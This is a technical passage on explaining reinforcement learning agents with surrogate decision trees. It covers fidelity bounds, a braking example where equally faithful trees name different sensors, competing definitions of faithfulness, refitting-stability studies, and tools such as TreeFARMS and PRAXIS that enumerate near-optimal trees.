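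An engineer can use this equation to see how much the two trees' mistakes overlap. If two trees with 96% fidelity disagree on 8% of held-out states, they make no mistakes on the same states. If they never disagree, they make the same mistakes, which suggests that trees of this size cannot capture something about the agent.

The bound applies to pairs of surrogates, and a whole Rashomon set can vary more. Fifty trees with 98% fidelity could each be wrong on a separate 2% of the states. Any two would agree on 96% of the states, but in every state one of the fifty would get the agent's action wrong.

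Two surrogates that each disagree only slightly with the agent can also give very different explanations. Suppose a vehicle's radar and camera both measure the distance to an obstacle in metres, giving readings $A$ and $B$ respectively. The agent brakes when $A + B < 10$, that is, when the average reading is below 5 metres. One surrogate, tree 1, brakes when $A < 5$ and does not use the camera, while another, tree 2, brakes when $B < 5$ and does not use the radar.

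The readings are usually close to each other. In 960 of 1,000 visited states, both are below 5 or both are at least 5, and there the agent and both trees take the same action. In the other 40 states, one reading is below 5 and the other isn't. Suppose these divide evenly into four groups:

| Example readings | Agent | Tree 1 ($A<5$) | Tree 2 ($B<5$) | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A=4$, $B=5.5$ | brakes | brakes | doesn't brake | 10 |
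| $A=4.5$, $B=6$ | doesn't brake | brakes | doesn't brake | 10 |
| $A=5.5$, $B=4$ | brakes | doesn't brake | brakes | 10 |
| $A=6$, $B=4.5$ | doesn't brake | doesn't brake | brakes | 10 |

Tree 1 matches the agent in the first and last rows, and tree 2 matches it in the middle two. Each tree is wrong in 20 of 1,000 states, so both have 98% fidelity. They disagree in 40 states, or 4%, which is exactly $2\varepsilon$.

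A person who sees only one of the trees would conclude that the agent brakes on radar (tree 1) or on the camera (tree 2). Either conclusion would be wrong, because the agent uses the two equally. If a new recording contained one more state of the first kind and one fewer of the second, tree 1 would have the higher fidelity, and a fitting program limited to a single test would choose it. With the opposite change, the program would choose tree 2.

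This kind of multiplicity depends on which trees the engineer allows. A larger tree could test both readings and correct some of the 40 mismatches. An oblique tree with the single test $A + B < 10$ would correct them all. Two surrogates with no mismatches on $d$ can disagree only on states with zero probability under $d$.

### Trees that differ where the agent does not go

The fidelity score does not limit how much two surrogates can disagree on states outside the distribution $d$ used to compute it. Suppose $d$ gives zero probability to a region $U$. For any surrogate $T_1$, we can construct a $T_2$ that chooses the same action as $T_1$ everywhere outside $U$ and a different action everywhere inside it. Fidelity is an average over states drawn from $d$, and none of them lie in $U$, so $T_1$ and $T_2$ have identical scores even though they disagree in every state of $U$.

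A size limit can rule out some of these alternatives, because adding a region to a tree may take extra leaves, but it doesn't rule out all of them. If no visited state has a radar reading between 4.8 and 5.2, every threshold in that gap gives the same fidelity with the same number of leaves. CART programs usually place the threshold at the midpoint of the gap, so the exact threshold in a published tree may reflect the software rather than the agent.

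The consequences show up when conditions change. Suppose that in later use a share $\delta$ of the states comes from $U$ and the rest still follow $d$. The bound becomes

$$P(T_1 \neq T_2) \le (1-\delta)\,2\varepsilon + \delta .$$

With 98% fidelity and one new state in ten, two surrogates could disagree on up to 13.6% of states, compared with 4% before.

In the braking example, a faulty camera produces such states. If the camera gets stuck at 20 metres, the sum of the readings is always at least 20, so the agent never brakes. Tree 2 never brakes either, but tree 1 still brakes whenever the radar reading falls below 5. A safety reviewer who had seen only tree 1 would approve a vehicle that a single camera fault can send into an obstacle. If the radar got stuck at 20 metres instead, only tree 1 would match the agent. The 98% figure covers neither case, because both sensors worked in every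 visited state.

The choice of region can even reverse a feature's apparent effect in a surrogate. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as an ordinary classifier, rather than an RL policy, on points described by two features. They then fitted logistic regressions to the network's outputs inside circles of different sizes around one chosen point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle but negative in smaller ones, where the regressions matched the network better. A reader would conclude from one regression that raising the feature makes a class more likely, and from another that it makes the class less likely. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates over a range of circle sizes.

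A surrogate can also be required to match the agent on every input. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that search for models with mathematical guarantees, including ways to compress a model without changing its behaviour. Any two surrogates guaranteed to match the same agent agree in every state. They can still be different trees that compute the same function, and a perfect match on outputs does not determine how the agent's network works internally.

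### Agents that act alike and differ inside

A program that fits a tree to recorded actions receives only the agent's states and actions. If two networks take the same action in every recorded state, the program receives the same data from both and, with the same settings and seed, returns the same tree. Suppose one network uses only the radar and the other only the camera, and the two readings matched throughout the recordings. The tree cannot correctly describe both networks. This argument holds for any fitting algorithm, any size of tree and any number of recordings of this kind. Matching policies do exist. Gross and colleagues verified the ones described earlier using model checking, which examines every state a policy can reach.

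If the two networks agree only in the recorded states, an engineer can tell them apart by changing one reading and leaving the other alone. If they agree on every possible input, no experiment on the inputs can distinguish them. For example, one network might add the readings and compare the sum with 10, while the other averages them and compares the average with 5. The engineer can find this difference only by examining the networks' internal calculations.

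Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make a similar argument about classifiers that decide on loans or job applications. They argue that, without assumptions about causes, observational data cannot establish whether a model applies the same reasoning to people from different groups, and conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that it does. The radar and camera networks show why observation alone is not enough. The limit is less severe for an agent in a simulator, because an engineer can set the inputs directly instead of waiting for informative states to occur.

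*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states the problem more generally. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that must answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system. If the answers don't determine a single explanation, incompatible explanations get the same score. Fidelity covers only one type of question, which action the agent takes in a state drawn from $d$. Tree 1 gives the wrong answer when we also ask what the agent would do if the camera read 20 metres.

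VIPER is a partial exception, because it uses the agent's Q-values as well as its actions. The Q-values give it more information, but they also mean that two agents with identical actions can produce different trees. Suppose two agents both brake when $A + B < 10$. The first agent's Q-values give a weight of 8 to each of the 20 states where only tree 1 is right, and a weight of 0.1 to each of the 20 states where only tree 2 is right. Tree 1's mistakes then have a total weight of $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ and tree 2's have $20 \times 8 = 160$, so VIPER's sample strongly favours tree 1's radar test. If the second agent's weights are reversed, the sample favours tree 2's camera test.

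Two agents that take the same action in every state of the same environment have the same exact Q-values, because these depend only on the environment and the policy. But VIPER uses the network's estimates, which can be inaccurate, particularly for actions the agent rarely tries. For agents without Q-values, VIPER uses log-probabilities instead. These can differ between two agents that both favour braking, even though recordings of their most likely actions would be identical. So if VIPER produces different trees for two agents, the cause may be a difference in their estimates or confidence rather than in the features they rely on.

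### What "faithful" claims

Whether any of this counts against a surrogate depends on what "faithful" means, and researchers use the word in two main ways.

On one reading, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes this view of language models and proposes a test in which an observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed question, both with and without the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the predictions.

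On the other reading, which Oh and Jin (2026) adopt in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, an explanation is faithful only if it is right about how the model reaches its output, for instance about which inputs the output depends on. They are mainly concerned with scientists who train a network on a natural phenomenon and then treat an explanation of the network as an account of the phenomenon. They object that a model can track outcomes perfectly without sharing the structure that produces them. The same objection applies to a surrogate tree, because it can track an agent's actions without computing them the way the agent does.

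The two readings would coincide if equal behaviour always meant equal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of explanations for language-processing systems assume this. Their Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They trace the use of fidelity to this assumption, because it implies that a surrogate that takes a different action from the model must reason differently. They also derive a second test from it, in which an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.

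Both tests are unreliable for the networks that act alike. A method that correctly gave separate explanations for the radar network and the camera network would fail the second test. The assumption is safe only when it covers inputs on which the two networks would act differently, and it fails altogether for networks that compute the same function in different ways.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that tests which look only at a language model's outputs measure whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation is faithful. A consistent result is also provisional, because another change to the input might expose an inconsistency.

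Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument against post-hoc explanation. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation that doesn't make the original redundant must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user may not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. She recommends using interpretable models from the start, as Vos and Verwer do when they train a tree directly.

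This argument is persuasive against a surrogate presented as a complete substitute for the agent, but less so against partial explanations, which can be entirely true. In the braking example, "The agent brakes whenever both readings are below 5 metres" is correct in every possible state, although it leaves out some cases in which the agent brakes.

Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate may use completely different features from the model, even when it performs almost identically. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may not depend on race except through them. She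 presents this only as a possibility because COMPAS is proprietary. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. By that standard, tree 1 and tree 2 are both reasonable summaries of when the vehicle brakes, but they don't explain why it brakes.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They argue that doctors who can make such predictions have some causal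 understanding of the system.

The defence works well for inputs that resemble the ones used to fit the surrogate, but it is weaker for the changes that matter most in a safety review. Tree 1 and tree 2 are almost equally good guides to ordinary driving, but they give opposite predictions when the camera is stuck at 20 metres and the radar reads 3 metres, so they can't both give a person a correct causal understanding of the agent. Hatherley and colleagues mention a partial remedy, combining several explanations instead of showing users only one. Seeing both trees would at least alert a reviewer that the evidence does not determine which sensor the agent uses.

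Recent work suggests that no single correct definition of faithfulness will settle the disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls faithfulness a common but incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. It analyses eight existing measures and finds that each depends on three choices: which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and use different substitutes for it.

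Shanklin and colleagues study feature scores and lists of important features, but their point also applies to surrogate trees. Suppose the radar reads 2 and the camera reads 3. The agent brakes, and tree 1's explanation is "because the radar reading is below 5". This could mean that the action depends on the radar, or that a low radar reading is enough to cause braking. Changing the radar reading to 20 stops the agent from braking, which supports the first claim. Changing the camera reading to 20 while the radar stays at 2 also stops it, which refutes the second.

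The setting sometimes determines which claim is relevant. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American credit rules, which require lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". They are claims about what the decision relied on, so a surrogate that only predicts rejections would not be enough.

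If a surrogate only has to predict the agent's actions, there is no reason to expect it to be unique. Many trees can predict the same agent well, and the only guarantee is that two trees with fidelity $1-\varepsilon$ agree with each other on at least $1-2\varepsilon$ of the distribution. If the surrogate has to show what the agent relies on, it is reasonable to expect a unique answer once "relies on" is defined. If it means that changing one sensor reading alone can change the action, the only correct answer for the braking agent is that it relies on both sensors, and each tree leaves one out. The order of the tests doesn't affect that answer, so predictively equivalent trees don't conflict. But the answer can't be determined from recordings in which the two readings always match, because an agent that used only one sensor would have produced the same data.

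## Experiments that fit the surrogate again and compare the results

An engineer can measure how often a fitting program returns a different surrogate by keeping the agent fixed, fitting the surrogate many times with fresh samples or seeds, and comparing the trees. The engineer can't infer this frequency just from knowing that many surrogates may match the agent equally well.

The agent has to stay fixed because retraining it could change its behaviour as well as the tree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses separate random seeds for the model and for SHAP, a widely used method of computing Shapley values, so that one can change while the other stays the same. Likewise, if surrogate trees differ although the agent has not changed, the difference must come from the fitting.

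Even models fitted to the same dataset can differ. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that this can happen when training is partly random and the class of models is not convex, meaning that the average of two models in the class may fall outside it. Small decision trees are not a convex class, because the average of two small trees is usually a larger tree.

### Five ways to compare two trees

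Suppose two refits to the same cart-pole agent produce trees P and Q, each with three tests. Tree P first tests the pole's angular velocity. It then tests the pole's angle in 600 of 1,000 held-out states and the cart's position in the other 400. Tree Q first tests the pole's angle, then its angular velocity in 700 states and the cart's velocity in the other 300. Each tree has a fidelity of 97%, and the two trees choose the same action in 940 states.

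A simple importance score for a feature is the share of held-out states in which the tree tests it. For tree P, the scores are 1 for angular velocity, 0.6 for angle, 0.4 for cart position and 0 for cart velocity. For tree Q, they are 1 for angle, 0.7 for angular velocity, 0.3 for cart velocity and 0 for cart position. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

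where $n$ is the number of features and $d$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here each of the four features moves by one rank, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out states | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
| Overlap of the feature sets | 2 shared features out of 4 used | 0.5 |
| Same root test | angular velocity against angle | no |
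| Rank correlation of importances | $1 - 24/60$ | 0.6 |
| Share of refits in which a feature appears | count over the 2 trees | angle and angular velocity 100%, cart position and cart velocity 50% |

The trees look nearly the same if judged only by agreement, but a reader would conclude from tree P that the agent uses the cart's position and from tree Q that it doesn't. Different roots alone would be a weaker warning, because trees with different roots can still be predictively equivalent. These trees choose different actions in 60 states, so they aren't equivalent.

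Agreement can also look high just because one action is common. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. If trees P and Q each push left in half the states, $P_e$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.88. But suppose two trees for a vehicle each brake in 5% of states. If they picked those states at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time, so an agreement of 94% gives a $\kappa$ of only about 0.37.

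The last measure in the table becomes more useful with more refits. If 52 of 100 trees used cart position and the other 48 used cart velocity instead, the engineer would have good reason to suspect that the two features can substitute for each other in the data.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures disagreement across a whole collection of models by its *ambiguity*, the share of held-out cases in which at least two of the models make different predictions. Ambiguity can be much higher than the disagreement between any two trees. It is 100% for the fifty trees in the previous section, which all err on different states.

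### A hundred refits of the same model

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, ran this kind of experiment on ordinary classifiers. The models to be explained were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. They trained one forest on each of eight datasets and kept it fixed. They then created new examples by adding random noise to the original records, and looked up the forest's output for each one.

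They then fitted 100 surrogate trees to each forest in two ways. Each tree had six layers, which allows up to 31 tests. The fixed-sample method drew one sample, nine times the size of the forest's training data, and grew the whole tree from it. The adaptive method drew more examples at each split until the choice of split was stable, up to 500,000 examples. They counted two trees as the same only if the features and thresholds matched throughout.

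| Dataset | Different trees in 100 refits, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 refits, adaptive | Refits that gave the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

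With the fixed sample, almost every refit produced a new tree. Both methods still matched the forests about equally well, with roughly 80% agreement or more on most datasets, so comparing their fidelity would not show that one method's trees were much less repeatable than the other's.

The original depression questionnaire has 88 questions, and the most common adaptive tree reduces it to at most five per patient while agreeing with the forest about 90% of the time. If a clinic uses this tree in place of the forest, it doesn't matter much that 14 of the 100 refits gave a different tree, because the clinic's decisions come from the tree itself. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish this use from using the tree to learn about the original model, which they argue requires reproducible explanations.

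### How many samples a split needs

The adaptive method depends on a test of whether a new sample would lead to the same split. Suppose the best split at a node beats a rival by a gap $\Delta$ in Gini impurity, measured on $n$ samples. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution to this gap. Both the old sample and a new one of the same size contain random error, so the gap in the new sample is roughly normal with mean $\Delta$ and variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The probability that the rival wins next time is

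$$p = P\left(Z > \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. To bring this probability below a chosen level $\alpha$, the engineer needs a sample size of

$$n' > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5%).

In the earlier CART example with 100 cart-pole states, the turning test beats the leaning test by a gap $\Delta$ of about 0.03. If $\sigma$ is 0.6, the leaning test has about a 36% chance of winning in a new sample of 100 states. To reduce this chance to 5%, the engineer needs about 2,200 states. If the gap were 0.003, the engineer would need about 220,000, because a gap one tenth the size requires a hundred times as many states.

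A split usually has many rivals, so Zhou and colleagues add up the probabilities for all of them and draw more samples until the total is below $\alpha$ or the sample reaches its limit. Even if each split is unlikely to change, the tree as a whole can be likely to. If each of 31 splits has a 95% chance of being the same again, the chance that the whole tree is the same is only $0.95^{31}$, or about 20%.

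### Testing whole trees instead of single splits

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) applied the same formula to complete surrogates. The method grows 100 candidate trees from separate samples and groups those that test the same features in the same positions, ignoring thresholds. It then finds the group containing the tree with the lowest loss and calculates the chance that a different group would contain it on a new sample. If that chance is too high, the method repeats the process with a larger sample, up to 100,000.

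They again kept a random forest fixed and ran each method 100 times, with trees up to three tests deep. On data about breast lumps seen in mammograms, the most common tree appeared in 44% of runs with samples of 1,000, while the new method produced the same tree every time. On the breast cancer data, the new method raised the share of runs that produced the most common tree from 11% to 94%.

The 2022 study also tested the adaptive method from 2018. On the breast cancer data, the method didn't settle on one tree, and the most common tree appeared in only 14% of runs. The 2018 study had found the same tree in 69 of 100 refits on this dataset, even though its trees were deeper and it also compared thresholds. The lower sample limit in 2022 (100,000 instead of 500,000) is a likely reason for the difference, so the 14% figure doesn't show that the older method can't work on these data.

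The breast cancer trees are hard to stabilise partly because they mostly test the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. These features rise and fall together, so several splits give nearly the same result. Cart position and velocity caused the same difficulty in the cart-pole data of Bastani and colleagues.

Greater depth makes the instability worse. When Zhou and colleagues allowed seven levels of splits on the breast cancer data, their method no longer made the trees more stable. Many deep trees had almost the same loss, and the test required more samples than they could compute. Surrogates of agents can be far deeper, like the trees of depth 15 and 20 described earlier.

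### Whether unlimited samples solve the problem

A natural reply to these results is that an engineer can add samples until the tree stops changing. A hospital has a limited number of patients, but a simulator can keep producing states, and the engineer can ask the agent for its action in each one.

Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They prove that if one split is strictly the best, the split chosen from $n$ random samples converges to it as $n$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/n$. If every split converges, so does the tree. Their proof considers one feature at a time and assumes that samples are spread evenly over its range, which is rarely true of visited states. In a simulation with nine splits, though, at least 97% of refits chose the same feature at every split.

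When several splits are equally good, however, the choice of split does not converge, which Lu and Lee call *split oscillation*. A program that breaks ties at random among $m$ equally good splits picks each in $1/m$ of refits, however large the sample. The braking agent from the previous section is an example if we allow the tree only one test. The radar tree and the camera tree both had 98% fidelity, so adding more states would not make the program choose one consistently.

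More samples do settle a near-tie, but we may learn very little about the agent from the result. Suppose the radar tree has a fidelity of 98.01% and the camera tree 97.99%, and the two trees still disagree in 4% of states. In the formula, $\Delta$ becomes the difference in fidelity, 0.0002, and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.04. The engineer would need about 5.4 million states to bring the risk of a different choice down to 5%. With more states than that, nearly every refit would return the radar tree, but only because it matches the agent in slightly more of the visited states. A reader could mistake this consistency for strong evidence that the agent brakes on radar.

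The 2022 results of Zhou and colleagues also suggest that different methods can consistently produce different trees. In all 100 runs on the mammogram data, their own method returned a tree with six features, including whether the lump has a spiky (spiculated) margin. With the same limit on samples, the 2018 method never used that feature, and its trees tested only whether the shape is irregular, whether the margin is clearly defined and whether the patient is at least 60. On the breast cancer data, the 2022 method's usual tree starts with the radius of the nuclei, while the four most common trees from the 2018 method all start with the perimeter. The comparison measures how often each tree recurs, not how closely it matches the forest, so one tree may match it better than the other.

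The stability of a surrogate also depends on where the samples come from. When Zhou and colleagues drew each feature independently, ignoring how the features normally occur together, trees with three levels of tests became more stable. They explain that this covers more of the feature space and makes the candidates easier to tell apart. But they add that the candidates may differ mainly on combinations that hardly ever occur. In the braking example, independent draws would produce many states where the radar reads 3 metres and the camera reads 20. The engineer could then rank the two trees with fewer samples, but the ranking would depend on sensor readings that the vehicle almost never gets.

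### Keeping the most typical tree

Another way to deal with instability is to fit many trees and show the reader a representative one. Trustee, a 2022 tool by Jacobs and colleagues, extracts several trees and keeps the one that agrees most with the others. Lu and Lee repeat the fit about 100 times at each split and keep the most common choice.

This protects the reader from an unusual tree that came from an unlucky sample, but it also hides any substantial minority. Suppose ten refits to the braking agent produce six radar trees and four camera trees. Trees of the same kind always agree, and trees of different kinds agree in 96% of states. A radar tree's average agreement with the other nine is

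$$\frac{5 \times 100\% + 4 \times 96\%}{9} \approx 98.2\%,$$

and a camera tree's is about 97.3%. The rule keeps a radar tree, and the reader never learns that four of the ten refits pointed to the camera. If a new set of ten happened to contain six camera trees, the rule would keep one of those instead.

Trees can agree closely with each other and still be wrong about the agent. All ten trees in this example leave out one of the two sensors that the agent uses. An engineer who keeps a single tree can at least report how many refits used each feature and show the tree that disagrees most with the chosen one.

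### Studies that retrain the model

In some related experiments, the model changes as well as the explanation. Lu and Lee fitted surrogate trees to two different models of Boston house prices. For a random forest, the three most important features were the social status of the neighbourhood, the number of rooms and air pollution. For a support vector machine, crime replaced pollution. They suggest that an estate consultant could show each client the tree that matches their concerns. This may be reasonable for someone who wants to learn about house prices, because both models may reflect something true about them. But a safety reviewer has one particular agent to approve, so they can't choose an explanation by preference.

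In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on recordings of real driving to predict a car's action in a traffic scene, such as steering left while driving slowly. These models are neither reinforcement learning agents nor surrogates for such agents. The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and all 100 performed within 5% of the best. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which take in all the objects in a scene and their relations, and kept the 32 that met the same standard.

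For each scene, they used SHAP to rank the features behind each model's explanation and compared the rankings with Kendall's $W$:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ measures the spread of the features' total ranks around their average. $W$ is 1 when all the rankings are the same and close to 0 when they show no overall agreement. For trees P and Q, $W$ is 0.8.

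The average $W$ was 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the neural networks. These values correspond to an average Spearman correlation between two models of about 0.31 and 0.04, compared with 0.6 for trees P and Q. Part of the disagreement may arise because two models' rankings could concern different objects. Each model first predicted which object was the reason for the car's action, and its ranking concerned that object. When Spieker and colleagues included only predictions that picked an object people had labelled as relevant, $W$ rose to 0.40 for the boosted trees and 0.14 for the neural networks.

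The boosted trees agreed much better on which features were most influential, with a kappa between 0.6 and 0.9. If surrogate trees behave similarly, the features in the upper levels will be more repeatable than those further down. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* warns that low agreement between rankings is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

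In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) retrained logistic regressions on the breast cancer data and the COMPAS rearrest data. Bensmail split each dataset into training and test cases in ten ways, with 1,000 runs for each split, then computed SHAP importances for every run and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm found two groups every time, with similar accuracy in both. In one comparison on the breast cancer data, a model from one group gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant, and a model from the other group gave it 4%. Both models were about 95% accurate overall.

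These results are good evidence that equally accurate models can have different explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations fall into two distinct types. The runs used different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, and the importances changed smoothly with that strength. The clustering algorithm had to choose from two to eight groups, so it would have split even a continuous range into at least two.

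When Bensmail fixed the regularisation, all the explanations became the same. This agreement is not reassuring, because the fitting program was deterministic and 1,000 runs on the same data produced one model 1,000 times. The same problem can arise when refitting a surrogate tree. If CART receives the same recording each time, a new seed may only matter where two tests are tied, and 100 identical trees would then be no evidence of what a new recording would produce.

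### Refitting the surrogate of an agent

All the refitting studies above concern ordinary classifiers and regression models, so they don't measure how much surrogates of reinforcement learning agents vary. Lu and Lee note that earlier work on fitting trees to complex models, including a 2019 study of deep reinforcement learning by Coppens and colleagues, did not consider stability. Engelhardt and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues fitted many surrogates to agents but compared returns, which don't show how often refitting changes a tree's root or the features it uses.

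The sample-size test assumes that samples are independent, but states from the same episode are not. Neighbouring states are nearly the same, so 2,200 states from five cart-pole episodes contain much less information than 2,200 from separate episodes. The test would therefore make a split look more stable than it is. With DAgger or VIPER, a small difference in an early tree can also change the training data for every later round.

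An engineer can allow for both by repeating the entire fitting procedure:

1. Keep the agent fixed and set aside one collection of held-out visited states for every comparison.
2. For each refit, record new episodes with new seeds and run the whole procedure again, including any DAgger or VIPER rounds.
3. Measure each tree's fidelity on the held-out states and keep the trees within a chosen tolerance of the best.
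4. Use the leaf test to identify trees that are only rearrangements of each other.
5. Report the five measures for the remaining trees, together with the states in which they disagree.

The number of refits determines which alternatives the engineer is likely to see. If a kind of tree comes up in 10% of refits, ten refits will miss it with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind that comes up in 5% of refits, the engineer needs 59 refits.

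Even if all 59 trees are identical, they were all fitted the same way. The engineer should then change one choice at a time, such as the depth limit, the weighting of states or the source of the training data, and refit. This will still miss trees that no fitting program produces, and finding those requires a search through the whole class of trees.

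## Experiments that list every tree of nearly equal fidelity

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong et al., 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists every tree in the Rashomon set. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset for classifiers, it found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds. The researchers also grew trees repeatedly on random subsets of the data, much as an engineer does when refitting. This gave about 20,000 different trees, most of which were not good enough to belong to the set.

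TreeFARMS can list surrogates of an agent when given recorded states labelled with the agent's actions. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for Pensieve, a deep reinforcement learning agent that sets the quality of streamed video.

### How TreeFARMS builds its list

TreeFARMS works with yes-or-no columns, so an engineer first has to turn each numerical feature into columns such as "angle at most 0.02". It then scores a tree $T$ by

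$$\mathrm{Obj}(T) = \ell(T) + \lambda H(T),$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the share of recorded states on which the tree's action differs from the agent's, $H(T)$ is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is a penalty per leaf. If $T^*$ is the tree with the lowest objective, the list contains every tree with

$$\mathrm{Obj}(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Obj}(T^*).$$

The tolerance is therefore a percentage of the best objective, and it allows for extra mismatches, extra leaves, or both. Suppose there are 100 recorded states, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the best tree has 5 mismatches and 3 leaves. Its objective is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the threshold is 0.10, so another tree may have two more mismatches, two more leaves, or one more of each.

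Checking every tree is impossible, because even 10 columns and a maximum depth of 4 allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees. TreeFARMS avoids most of them by calculating the lowest objective that any completion of an unfinished tree could reach. Suppose an unfinished tree has one finished leaf with 7 mismatches, and its other side is still open. Any completion will have at least two leaves, so its objective will be at least 0.09, which is within the threshold. Now suppose the open side contains two pairs of states, where the two states in each pair have the same answers in every column but the agent acted differently in them. Any tree assigns both states in a pair the same action, so it must get at least one of them wrong. This raises the minimum to 0.11, which is over the threshold, so TreeFARMS discards the unfinished tree and all its completions.

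A test at the root divides the states into two groups, and TreeFARMS can look for good subtrees in each group separately. It then combines them. For one choice of root test, the results might be:

| | 3 right subtrees with objective 0.05 | 20 right subtrees with objective 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 left subtrees with objective 0.03 | 0.08 (6 trees) | 0.09 (40 trees) |
| 10 left subtrees with objective 0.05 | 0.10 (30 trees) | 0.11 (over the threshold) |

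The list gains 76 trees, but TreeFARMS stores only three pairs of groups because it keeps subtrees with the same objective together. It also reuses a group's subtrees whenever a different series of tests leads to the same states. Six of the 76 trees tie for the best objective, so even a program guaranteed to find an optimal tree would have to pick one of them arbitrarily.

Some lists are still too long to store. For the COMPAS rearrest data, a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% give about $10^{12}$ trees. In such cases TreeFARMS can draw trees at random from its compact representation.

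A tree can also score well on the objective without ever predicting a rare action. If an agent brakes in 5% of states, a single-leaf tree that never predicts braking has a fidelity of 95%. Xin and colleagues give an example with ordinary data where the best tree by the usual objective is a single leaf, while the best by balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, has six leaves. They prove that a list with a high enough threshold also includes every tree that is near-best by balanced accuracy, so an engineer can make one long list and then filter it.

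### A faster list that may miss some trees

TreeFARMS needs far more time and memory as the number of columns grows. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that TreeFARMS finished on only 4 of 24 datasets within limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. The paper's own program, PRAXIS, finished on all 24. On the COMPAS data, PRAXIS needed 0.09 seconds and 130 megabytes, compared with 65 seconds and 3,742 megabytes for TreeFARMS.

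PRAXIS saves time by estimating how good a split is. It quickly grows one good subtree on each side of the split, and drops the split if the two objectives add up to more than the threshold. TreeFARMS drops a split only if no completion could stay within the threshold. The PRAXIS estimate can be too high, so the list can miss trees that are within the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and PRAXIS finds subtrees with objectives of 0.04 and 0.07. It drops the split because the total is 0.11. If a slower search would have found a subtree with an objective of 0.05 on the second side, the list is missing a tree with a total of 0.09.

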